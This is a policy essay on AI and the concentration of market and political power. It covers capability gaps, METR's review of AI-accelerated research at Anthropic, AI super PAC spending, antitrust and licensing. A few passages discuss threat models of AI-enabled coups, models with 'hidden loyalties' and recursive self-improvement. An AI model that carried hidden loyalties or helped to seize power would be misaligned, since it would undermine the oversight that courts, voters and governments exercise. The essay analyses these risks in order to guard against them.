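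Market measures such as price would miss this kind of power. Anthropic first planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input to the model and $125 per million of output. The current version, Mythos 5.2, starts at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a welcome cut of 68 percent in about seven months, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can buy the model at that price.

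Developers also decide what a model will say. The public can use Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block or limit its answers in areas such as hacking and biology. Anthropic announced and explained these limits, but a developer could set others without telling anyone. Suppose a ministry uses a model to draft rules for AI companies, and the developer has adjusted the model to favour light rules. This is political influence as long as officials can notice the slant and reject the draft. It becomes more serious if they can no longer detect the slant or do the work without the model.

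The third decision is when to withdraw service, and in June the American government took that decision away from Anthropic. The broadcaster DW reported that the export controls on Mythos and Fable applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ended the controls in a letter on 30 June, which is quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

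For two months Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, but it lost that control as soon as the US government objected. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that companies will overpower governments, but less to a hospital in another country, because its patients can't vote for Anthropic's directors or the American president.

### What to measure instead of market share

Suppose five developers each have 20 percent of the market, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 2,000. One of them then trains a model a year ahead of the others' models and keeps it for internal use. The index stays at 2,000 because the developer hasn't sold anything new, but the balance of power has changed a great deal.

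This change would show up in the capability gap, the difference in ability between the strongest AI that one party can use and the strongest that others can use. Researchers often state the gap in months. Published comparisons mostly cover released models. Raschka, for example, found that the best open-weight model was three months behind the best closed one. The gap between a developer's internal model and the best model on sale may matter more.

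The same lead in months can also represent different amounts of progress. If a developer is three months ahead and progress doubles in speed, its three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. The developer could therefore gain power over its rivals while the gap in months stayed the same.

The number of people with exclusive access also matters, because a gap between those with access and those without is less dangerous if thousands of people have access. By June, about 200 organisations had Mythos. They are a tiny part of the market, but that many organisations would find it hard to conspire, especially since many of them compete with each other. It is more worrying if even a few people can use the strongest model without safeguards or review of what they do. An outsider would need a developer's access records to count them.

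A state's dependence on one supplier is easier to measure, at least for the state itself. An army that runs 90 percent of its automated systems on one developer's model and 10 percent on another's has a concentration index of 90² + 10² = 8,200, even if the wider market is competitive. The calculation should use the underlying models rather than the contractors that sell them. The time the army would need to switch also matters, because a supplier it can replace in a week has much less power over it than one it can't replace for five years.

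The remaining measure is whether outside checks work. This is hard to quantify, but it depends on whether inspectors can enter without an invitation, examine internal models, and publish what they find, and whether anyone can then make the developer stop.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for power because a developer whose models help build better models could gain the kind of lead that exclusive access depends on. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

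METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark index showed progress 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead is ahead by nearly six months of progress at the old speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, and a calculation that included other developers' models showed progress only 1.4 times as fast.

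Outsiders could not have learned this from the models on sale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its usual rate. The data on internal models ruled out that reading. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

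Anthropic's own publications did not fully substitute for inspection. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up in progress from AI at less than double, which is a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also read a confidential version, which described a speed-up of more than double as plausible, and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticized the company in May, judging that its February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

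METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, accepts the finding and considers it extremely important in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), even though she could not see the redacted reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

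METR entered by invitation, saw a great deal, published its conclusions but only part of the evidence, and had no power to make Anthropic do anything. Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. METR was not looking for a plot and found nothing to suggest one. It also described its access as unprecedented, so outsiders probably know even less about the other developers.

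### How far the sceptics are right

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting sudden upheaval from AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work around it. Developers can train a better model in months, but hospitals, courts and armies take much longer to rely on it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to control, not just on its intelligence. If they are right, a president could not replace an army with robots before soldiers, judges and voters had time to react.

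Narayanan and Kapoor include concentrated power, along with mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy, among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because society would then depend on a small number of suppliers.

A plotter who relied on a lead in AI capabilities would probably have months to act, not years, because capabilities spread quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had scored 61 percent on a hacking benchmark, against 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, in the results that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. The comparison is rough because the two companies' scores come from different tasks, and Mythos 5.2 had meanwhile reached 76.3 percent.

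*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. For example, handing decisions to AI doesn't show that people have lost control if they can still overrule or replace the system. A coup that needs five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding. But the steps may not be independent. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it both to plan the deployment of loyal systems and to hide secret loyalties, so success at one step would make the others easier.

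In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption by saying that many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. But this is little evidence about armies, where soldiers can't adopt combat robots on their own. Slow adoption is a strong argument against the scenario of a loyal AI workforce, which requires governments to rebuild themselves around AI. It is a much weaker argument against exclusive access, because a developer can use a new model on the day it finishes training.

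Institutions may also adapt too slowly if AI speeds up everything else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Courts and legislatures would have similar trouble in a fast-moving crisis over AI because they follow fixed procedures and work at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, within and across countries.

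The sceptics' best point is still that the coup scenarios need much more capable AI than anyone has shown. AI has closed part of that gap since 2025. Anthropic said in April that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR found in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. No army has robots that could replace its infantry, either. A coup by machines is therefore a risk to prepare for rather than a present danger, but companies and governments already control who may use the strongest models.

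Narayanan and Kapoor have since found some agreement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay the two groups wrote together, says that a secret, rapid acceleration of this kind would be bad and that governments should watch for it.

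## When market power becomes political power, and when it does not

A dominant developer could gain political power without a coup. It could spend its profits on politics and use the results to protect those profits. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Renaissance Florence. Economists have good evidence for parts of the circle, but most of it concerns influence, and a firm needs more than influence to coerce anyone.

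### How profits buy rules

Suppose a developer has enough market power to earn $2 billion a year more than it would under competition. It spends $50 million of this on lobbyists and donations and persuades the legislature to pass a testing rule that costs each developer $300 million. The dominant developer can easily afford the tests, but most start-ups can't. Fewer rivals enter the market, so the dominant developer keeps its extra profits and can pay for more lobbying next year.

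Competition weakens the circle, according to the economics blog ProMarket's summary of Zingales's article. Firms in a competitive market have no extra profits to spend on political influence, and they have less reason to seek it because each gets only a small part of the benefit. If a rule is worth $100 million to an industry of 100 equal firms, each gains $1 million, and none would pay $10 million to get it. A firm with half the market would gain $50 million and might well pay that much.

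Any step can fail. The developer may prefer to spend its money on chips, its lobbyists may lose, or they may win a rule that helps rivals just as much. Repealing a reporting duty, for example, saves money for every developer that has to report and keeps nobody out of the market.

### Lobbying after a merger

If market power encourages political spending, firms should lobby more after they merge. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tests this with American data. It starts from a simple model in which two firms sell the same product at a price of A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, R is the effect of favourable regulation, such as a barrier against a competing product, and Q is the firms' total output. Each unit costs 1 to make.

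With A = 10 and no favourable rule, the two competitors earn 9 each. A rule with R = 3 raises this to 16 each, a gain of 7 per firm and 14 in total. If the firms merge, the same rule raises their profit from 20.25 to 36, a gain of 15.75. The merged firm gains more than the two competitors combined because competitors would expand output and pass more of the benefit to customers. It also can't leave the lobbying to another firm. If the rule cost 10 to win, neither competitor would pay for it alone, but the merged firm would.

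Cowgill and colleagues matched records of mergers, federal lobbying and campaign donations from 1999 to 2017 for more than 15,000 companies, most of them listed on a stock exchange. They treated companies that would later merge as one unit from the start, so if two companies each spent $200,000 on lobbying before merging, only spending above $400,000 afterwards counted as an increase.

Companies don't merge at random, so the economists used two methods. One compared the same companies before and after a merger, with other companies as a control group, and adjusted for revenue, industry trends and the election cycle. The other used economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some companies more than others and don't depend on any one company's plans for lobbying.

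Both methods gave similar results. After an average merger, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms usually spent. The chance that a firm had set up its own lobbying team for the first time rose by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, which is sizeable given that only 8 percent of firms lobbied at the start of the period. This change tends to last, since firms with such a team lobbied in 87 percent of the later half-years. Campaign donations rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis this increase could not be distinguished from chance.

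The increase was larger when the merging firms were in the same industry, which fits the theory that reduced competition drives it. Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether firms were simply lobbying to get the merger approved, and found little sign of extra spending before the merger.

These results are good evidence that mergers lead to more political spending, but they don't show what the money bought. An earlier study by McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry was and how concentrated its lobbying was. Equitable Growth, a think tank sympathetic to the merger study, considers the study's findings not yet robust enough for antitrust enforcers to use in measuring political power.

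### AI money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 American midterm elections, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.) The money came from two opposing networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

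Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future therefore defeated a legislator it disliked but did not get an opponent of AI safety elected.

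The industry did worse in November. Its largest investment in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The success rates these groups advertise are misleading, because super PACs can raise them by backing candidates who would have won anyway. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

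The midterm results also don't show that voters punished politicians for supporting AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts 13 strong supporters of AI among the 15 House Republicans who lost. But Republicans did badly in general, and the count doesn't include how many of the Republicans who won supported AI just as strongly.

Election results can understate influence, because a legislator may drop a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from this kind of fear. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law that the industry wanted. That is a reason not to judge influence by election results alone, though it doesn't prove that the spending led to the law.

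The midterms are weak evidence for the Medici circle. The largest known donations came from the personal fortunes of investors and an executive, and the market for frontier models is still competitive, so monopoly profits probably didn't pay for much of the campaign. People connected with rival developers also funded opposite sides. If one company had owned both OpenAI and Anthropic, Bores might have had $8.1 million spent against him without the $15 million in support.

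### Influence outside elections

Companies can also influence rules through private meetings, jobs for former officials and public relations. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 such mechanisms in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 themselves and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act.

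Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 249 instances. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The researchers also recorded the arguments people used to justify corporate influence, and the most common was that regulation stifles innovation.

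The initial disagreement shows how hard it is to recognise capture, even for people who helped to define it. The choice of articles also made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of those the researchers had collected themselves but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Their definition is also broad enough to include disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, but a company can break a law without steering the regulator.

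Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, so their study is more useful as a catalogue of methods. One of their examples does concern the content of a rule. They report that the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies took part in drafting, grew weaker with each version until its human rights protections were optional.

### What a firm needs besides influence

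In all these cases, other people still made the decision. South Carolina's voters rejected Graham, and European officials could have kept the stronger draft. Anthropic had political allies too, but it had to obey the June export controls on Mythos.

A firm's influence becomes political power when the people who could refuse it can no longer do so. This can happen when the public comes to depend on the firm. Marciniak's study of big technology companies suggests that a company's private decisions most endanger people's rights under four conditions: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they can't easily replace the provider, they can't see how it makes decisions, and nobody can effectively review those decisions.

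Market power mostly concerns only one of these conditions, how hard the provider is to replace. Suppose every hospital in a country depends on one developer's model and can't do without it. If a court can examine the developer's decisions and order it to restore service, the developer can overcharge but can't do as it likes. If no court will hear the hospitals' complaint, the developer governs part of the health system, even if it never lobbies anyone.

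The other way is for the firm to acquire its own force and legal authority. The English East India Company had the power to wage war and the legal power to detain people. Zingales notes that the largest corporations of 2015 lacked both powers, though they had most of the resources of a state.

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For most of its first century and a half, its power in London consisted of influence. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry uncovered bribes the company had paid to keep its privileges, and three years later Parliament chartered a rival company anyway. The two merged in 1709.

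In Bengal, by contrast, the East India Company largely became the government, so it no longer had to persuade one. Royal charters allowed it to keep troops and make war. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and later beat the Mughal emperor's army too. In 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who enforced tax collection.

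The trading monopoly helped pay for this but wasn't enough by itself. The Levant Company held a similar monopoly on English trade with the Ottoman Empire but never governed any Ottoman territory. It had no conquering army, and it faced a state that could still defend itself.

Competition did not remove the East India Company's political power, either. Parliament opened most trade with India to other British merchants in 1813 and ended the company's commercial business in 1833. The company governed British India for another 25 years without a share of any market, until the Crown took over in 1858 after a rebellion by the company's own Indian soldiers.

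### The four combinations

Market concentration and political concentration can therefore occur together or separately. The table gives one case for each combination. The case involving the president is invented, and the others are real.

| | Low political concentration | High political concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low market concentration** | American wheat farming | Ten AI developers competing to serve a president whom no court or voter can remove |
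| **High market concentration** | AT&T before 1984, under public regulation | The East India Company in Bengal after 1765 |

To see the difference, suppose an AI developer holds each position in turn and is split into two equal companies. The split always halves the developer's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, so splitting a monopoly lowers the index from 10,000 to 5,000. An AI developer is easier to split than a railway in one respect, because both new companies can have a complete copy of the model. Customers could immediately choose between two sellers. But the models would start out identical, with the same flaws and the same hidden loyalties, if any.

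Tens of thousands of American farms grow wheat, and none can set the price. Splitting an AI developer with 2 percent of sales in a similar market would lower the concentration index by two points, hardly affect customers, and leave political power where it was. Market power is not the only source of political influence, since wheat farmers lobby through associations and receive federal subsidies. But Congress can cut the subsidies, and no farmer can force anyone to buy wheat.

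For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States and most local service. It was a powerful lobbyist, but federal and state commissions regulated its rates, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued to break it up. Under the resulting settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone business to seven regional companies in 1984. The settlement divided local service by territory, so most households still had only one local telephone company.

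Splitting an AI developer into two companies with the same model and the same customers would increase competition, but it would change little about political power if regulators and courts could already overrule the original company. The two companies might lobby against each other or fund the same trade association.

Public control is another alternative to splitting up AI developers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* proposes applying utility law to AI, including rules on prices and a duty to serve customers without discrimination, and suggests that governments offer some services themselves. It argues for this approach partly on the grounds that antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. These measures could protect customers even if the number of developers stayed the same, but they would also give officials more power over the developers,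 so they are safe only if someone can check that power.

Suppose ten developers each have 10 percent of the market, so the market concentration index is 1,000. They compete for contracts to monitor the opposition for a president who has dismissed the constitutional court and cancelled elections. Splitting one developer into two equal firms lowers the index to 950, but it also gives the president an eleventh bidder, which may make the monitoring cheaper and better.

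Competition could even make matters worse, because if one developer refuses to take part, the president can give the contract to another. A monopolist's refusal would be a much bigger obstacle, at least until the president seized the company. A post from the free-market think tank AIER criticises Zingales for overlooking the possibility of governments controlling companies rather than the reverse. Zingales's circle does start with the firm, so it is a poor guide to this case.

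A developer in the East India Company's position would own the only powerful model, command its own armed robots and collect payments that nobody could refuse. Splitting it would help customers if the two new companies competed, but the political effect is less certain. If the two companies' leaders were rivals in the same territory, people threatened by one could turn to the other for an equally good model. If they divided the territory, each could rule its part as before, just as a separate company in Madras would have done little for a weaver in Bengal.

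Enforcement is also a problem, because a court can split a developer only if the developer, or the police, will obey the court. Courts are therefore least able to split the companies whose political power makes a break-up most necessary. A break-up can reduce this danger only if it comes early, while the company has influence but not the power to defy a court.

### Should antitrust law protect democracy?

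Lawyers have argued for decades about whether antitrust law should try to prevent political harm. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1914 that firms with market power would also seek political power. Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, wrote in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that it was "bad history, bad policy, and bad law" to exclude political values from antitrust. He feared that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic political pressure, and that if a few giants dominated the economy, the government would have to interfere much more in business. He still wanted economic analysis to remain central, with political concerns as an additional reason for strictness.

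More recent reformers call themselves neo-Brandeisians. They include Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, and Tim Wu, who wrote *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). They want antitrust law to protect a market structure in which no firm becomes too powerful, even if a large firm's prices are low. On this view, waiting for proof of harm to consumers is a mistake, because by then the firm may have enough influence to stop the case.

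The opposing view owes most to Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), which argued that consumer welfare should be antitrust law's only goal. A court can estimate whether a merger will raise prices by 5 percent, but it has no accepted way to decide whether a company has too much political influence, so companies would not know in advance which mergers a political test would allow. Blocking an efficient merger for political reasons could also raise prices, while doing little about the influence that small firms, such as farms, exercise through associations. Rules on lobbying and campaign finance address the problem more directly.

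Suppose two leading AI developers want to merge, and each has been funding the other's political opponents. A court that considers only consumers might approve the merger if several good rivals remain and the merged company can train better models at lower cost. Pitofsky would also count the loss of one side of the political argument against the merger. The findings on mergers and lobbying support this to some extent, and the researchers suggest on the policy site VoxEU that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. But they also describe lobbying and campaign finance rules as complements to antitrust, so accepting their evidence doesn't require choosing between antitrust and those rules.

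The neo-Brandeisians are right that market power can feed political influence, and merger control is a sensible tool because regulators can use it before the harm occurs. Their argument is weaker against a ruler who already controls the state. If antitrust officials are allowed to break up a company for having too much political power, an unchecked president can use the same rule against the one developer that refuses to monitor the opposition. A test based on consumer harm would at least make that abuse easier to recognise, provided an independent court still exists to apply it.

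## What licensing does to competition

Licensing can reduce the number of AI developers without a merger that antitrust officials could block. A small developer may close because it can't meet the conditions of a licence, and other founders may decide not to start a company. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general licensing law for frontier AI, so most of the evidence on these effects comes from other industries.

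### The cost of compliance

Suppose a licence costs each developer $20 million a year in tests, auditors, lawyers and security. The cost barely depends on sales, because checking a model for dangerous abilities takes about as much work whether it has a thousand users or a billion. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of it on the licence, while one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent, which could be its entire profit. If the law exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, as the state laws do for their heavier duties, the smaller developer would pay nothing.

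Critics of Anthropic often argue that compliance costs favour large companies. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), writes that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits but a start-up can't. He contrasts audits with liability, which costs a developer more the more its product does. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller adds that a ten-person start-up can't staff a complex compliance programme. That is true, but companies that small rarely train frontier models. The developer most at risk is a medium-sized one that has raised enough money to train a competitive model but doesn't yet have many customers.

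Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the European Union's AI Act, cites one estimate of up to €400,000 to make an AI system or model comply and another of up to 17 percent on top of development costs. For a model that costs $1 billion to develop, €400,000 is trivial, but 17 percent is $170 million. A fixed cost is hardest on small developers, while a percentage of development costs is equally hard on everyone.

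If compliance costs were driving out small developers, those developers would be spending a much larger share of their revenue on compliance than the leaders. Some would also close or sell themselves soon after the rules took effect.

### Waiting for permission

A developer that needs permission also loses time. An earlier draft of President Trump's June order on AI security provided for government access up to 90 days before release. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Mowshowitz welcomes the cut in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* (2026) because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

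The OECD's price index for language models falls by roughly half each year. At that rate, a model that goes on sale 90 days late will sell for about 16 percent less than it would have on time, and one 30 days late for about 6 percent less. If the developer had expected $200 million from the model, a 16 percent cut would cost it $32 million, more than the $20 million for compliance.

Every applicant has to wait for a license, but an established developer can keep selling its current model. A start-up waiting to release its first model has nothing to sell and still has to pay its researchers. If it spends $30 million a month, a three-month wait costs it $90 million.

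Delay can also help challengers. If only the most capable models need permission, the leaders have to wait while smaller developers catch up. Whether waiting favours established firms therefore depends on which models the law covers, and on whether officials take longer over applications from unfamiliar companies. The second point is easy to check if the authority publishes its approval times by size of developer. (Waiting also leaves the developer's own staff with a model that nobody else can use, which matters more for political power than for competition.)

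### Uncertainty about approval

Suppose investors think a model has an 80 percent chance of approval. To be as attractive as a model that is sure of approval, it would have to earn 25 percent more revenue if approved. A developer with five different models can survive a refusal, but a start-up with one model may not, so investors would probably ask for a larger share of the start-up.

In 2026, the American government created this kind of uncertainty without a licensing law. The administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI could afford to wait for those decisions, but a start-up in the same position would have had to tell its investors that it didn't know which customers it could serve. Developers also couldn't consult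 the federal framework, which Conner found was still unpublished in October.

The classified tests are another problem for newcomers. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), praised the White House order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents. It is hard to prepare for a test you can't see, and a developer that has been through it several times and employs people with security clearances has a better idea of what to expect. A higher refusal rate for first-time applicants would be consistent with this disadvantage, although their models might also be less safe.

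### Standards based on what the leaders do

A regulator that needs a safety standard quickly will probably start with the leading developers' own practices. Those developers can then comply at almost no extra cost, while a developer that works differently has to change its practices. For example, a standard might require developers to monitor users' conversations for signs of misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers may already do this, but a developer of open-weight models can't, because its users run the model on their own computers.

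Standards can protect existing firms even when they serve a good purpose. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) examines the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damage roads, so some limit made sense, but trucks had also begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so couldn't replace a train, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

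Stigler then compared all 48 states. Weight limits for four-wheel trucks were higher in states with better roads, more trucks on farms, and longer average rail journeys, where trucks competed less with trains. States where the average rail journey was 100 miles longer allowed about 2,900 pounds more, other things being equal. Together, the three factors accounted for half the variation between states. This comparison can't prove that railways wrote the rules, but concern for the roads alone wouldn't explain why the length of rail journeys mattered.

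These limits were standards, not licences, and a transparency law with required audits could have the same problem. In AI, the best sign of this problem would be a rule that copies the details of one company's procedures and excludes other methods that work equally well.

### Exemptions for existing models

Legislators may exempt models that are already on sale, since withdrawing them would disrupt their customers. Developers of those models can then keep selling while newcomers wait for permission. In most cases the advantage would be brief, because AI models usually lose their lead within months. It would last much longer if the exemption also covered updates, because a developer could improve an exempt model for years, replace most of it and still call it the same product.

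An authority could see whether this was happening by retesting exempt models after each major update. It could also check whether customers kept using those models while better ones were waiting for approval.

### Limits on open-weight models

A release licence is especially hard for developers of open-weight models to get. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can revoke the licence and order the developer to shut off access. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take it back, so a cautious regulator has a reason to refuse the licence.

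A licensing rule that removes open-weight models would also hurt customers, including those who never use such models, because developers of closed models could raise their prices and lose fewer customers. A widening gap between the prices of closed models and the cost of running them would be a sign that the rule had weakened competition.

This was already in dispute in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, describes an open letter that Nvidia organised against such restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick thinks the limits it wants would remove what makes open-weight models useful. The signatories have interests too, and Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies that run open-weight models.

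A licence may not keep these models away from people who ignore the law. Wheeler, writing for Brookings, compares the models to pirate radio. While he chaired the FCC, it shut down a station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar point about training. Falcon, one of the best open models at the time, was trained on fewer than 400 chips over two months, for an estimated cost of less than $1 million. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the cost of training a model of any given ability to keep falling until too many people could train one for anyone to police.

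Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would increase concentration. This is consistent with the claim that nobody can enforce a licensing rule. A criminal can use an unlicensed model, but a hospital with lawyers and insurers won't, so licensing could leave the hospital with fewer suppliers without stopping the criminal.

### If two developers leave

The effect on measured concentration can be large. Take the invented market in which five developers have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. If the two smallest can't get a licence and the other three take over their customers in proportion to their own sales, the remaining shares are 40, 33.3 and 26.7 percent:

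40² + 33.3² + 26.7² ≈ 1,600 + 1,111 + 711 ≈ 3,420

If both small developers leave, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises from 2,250 to about 3,420, the level of a market with 2.9 equal firms. If only the smallest leaves, the index rises to about 2,650. If the law exempts both and they stay, the index doesn't change.

A merger that raised the index by 1,170 points in this market would be presumptively illegal, but a licensing rule with the same effect would not need approval from the antitrust agencies because it involves no merger. Legislators could close this gap by requiring the licensing authority to publish an estimate of how its rules affect market entry.

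The calculation may overstate the effect, because a new developer could enter and some customers might stop using AI. It may also understate the effect, because the index can't include companies that would have started without the rule.

### What happened in industries with licences

Stigler used the trucks to illustrate his wider theory that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. A cash subsidy is less useful to existing firms because it attracts newcomers who want a share. He pointed to the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A $2.5 billion subsidy would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

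His best evidence came from industries with true licences. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation cut entry into commercial banking by 60 percent through its power to insure new banks. More than 5,000 trucking companies a year applied for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers fell over the decades while the freight they carried grew immensely.

Stigler also described limits on how much large firms could gain from regulation. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Regulatory procedures were also expensive for every firm. He cited a finding that the costs and delays of federal reviews made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

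The theory fits the AI industry only partly. If licensing simply favoured established developers, they would all be asking for it, but they disagree. Altman asked for it in 2023, but OpenAI's president has since helped to fund a campaign for light regulation. Perhaps established firms disagree because they can't be sure that licensing would favour them.

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between states, which routes they could use and what they could charge. An airline needed a "trunk" certificate to fly the major routes. According to *Airline Deregulation*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Ascik 1978), the Board received 79 applications for trunk certificates between 1950 and 1978 and granted none. New airlines did start after 1938, 86 in all, but only in other parts of the business.

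Licensing probably raised fares a lot. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need the Board's permission, and they charged about half as much as airlines that did. Defenders of the Board replied that these airlines flew busy routes and had no duty to serve small towns, so licensing can't explain the whole difference.

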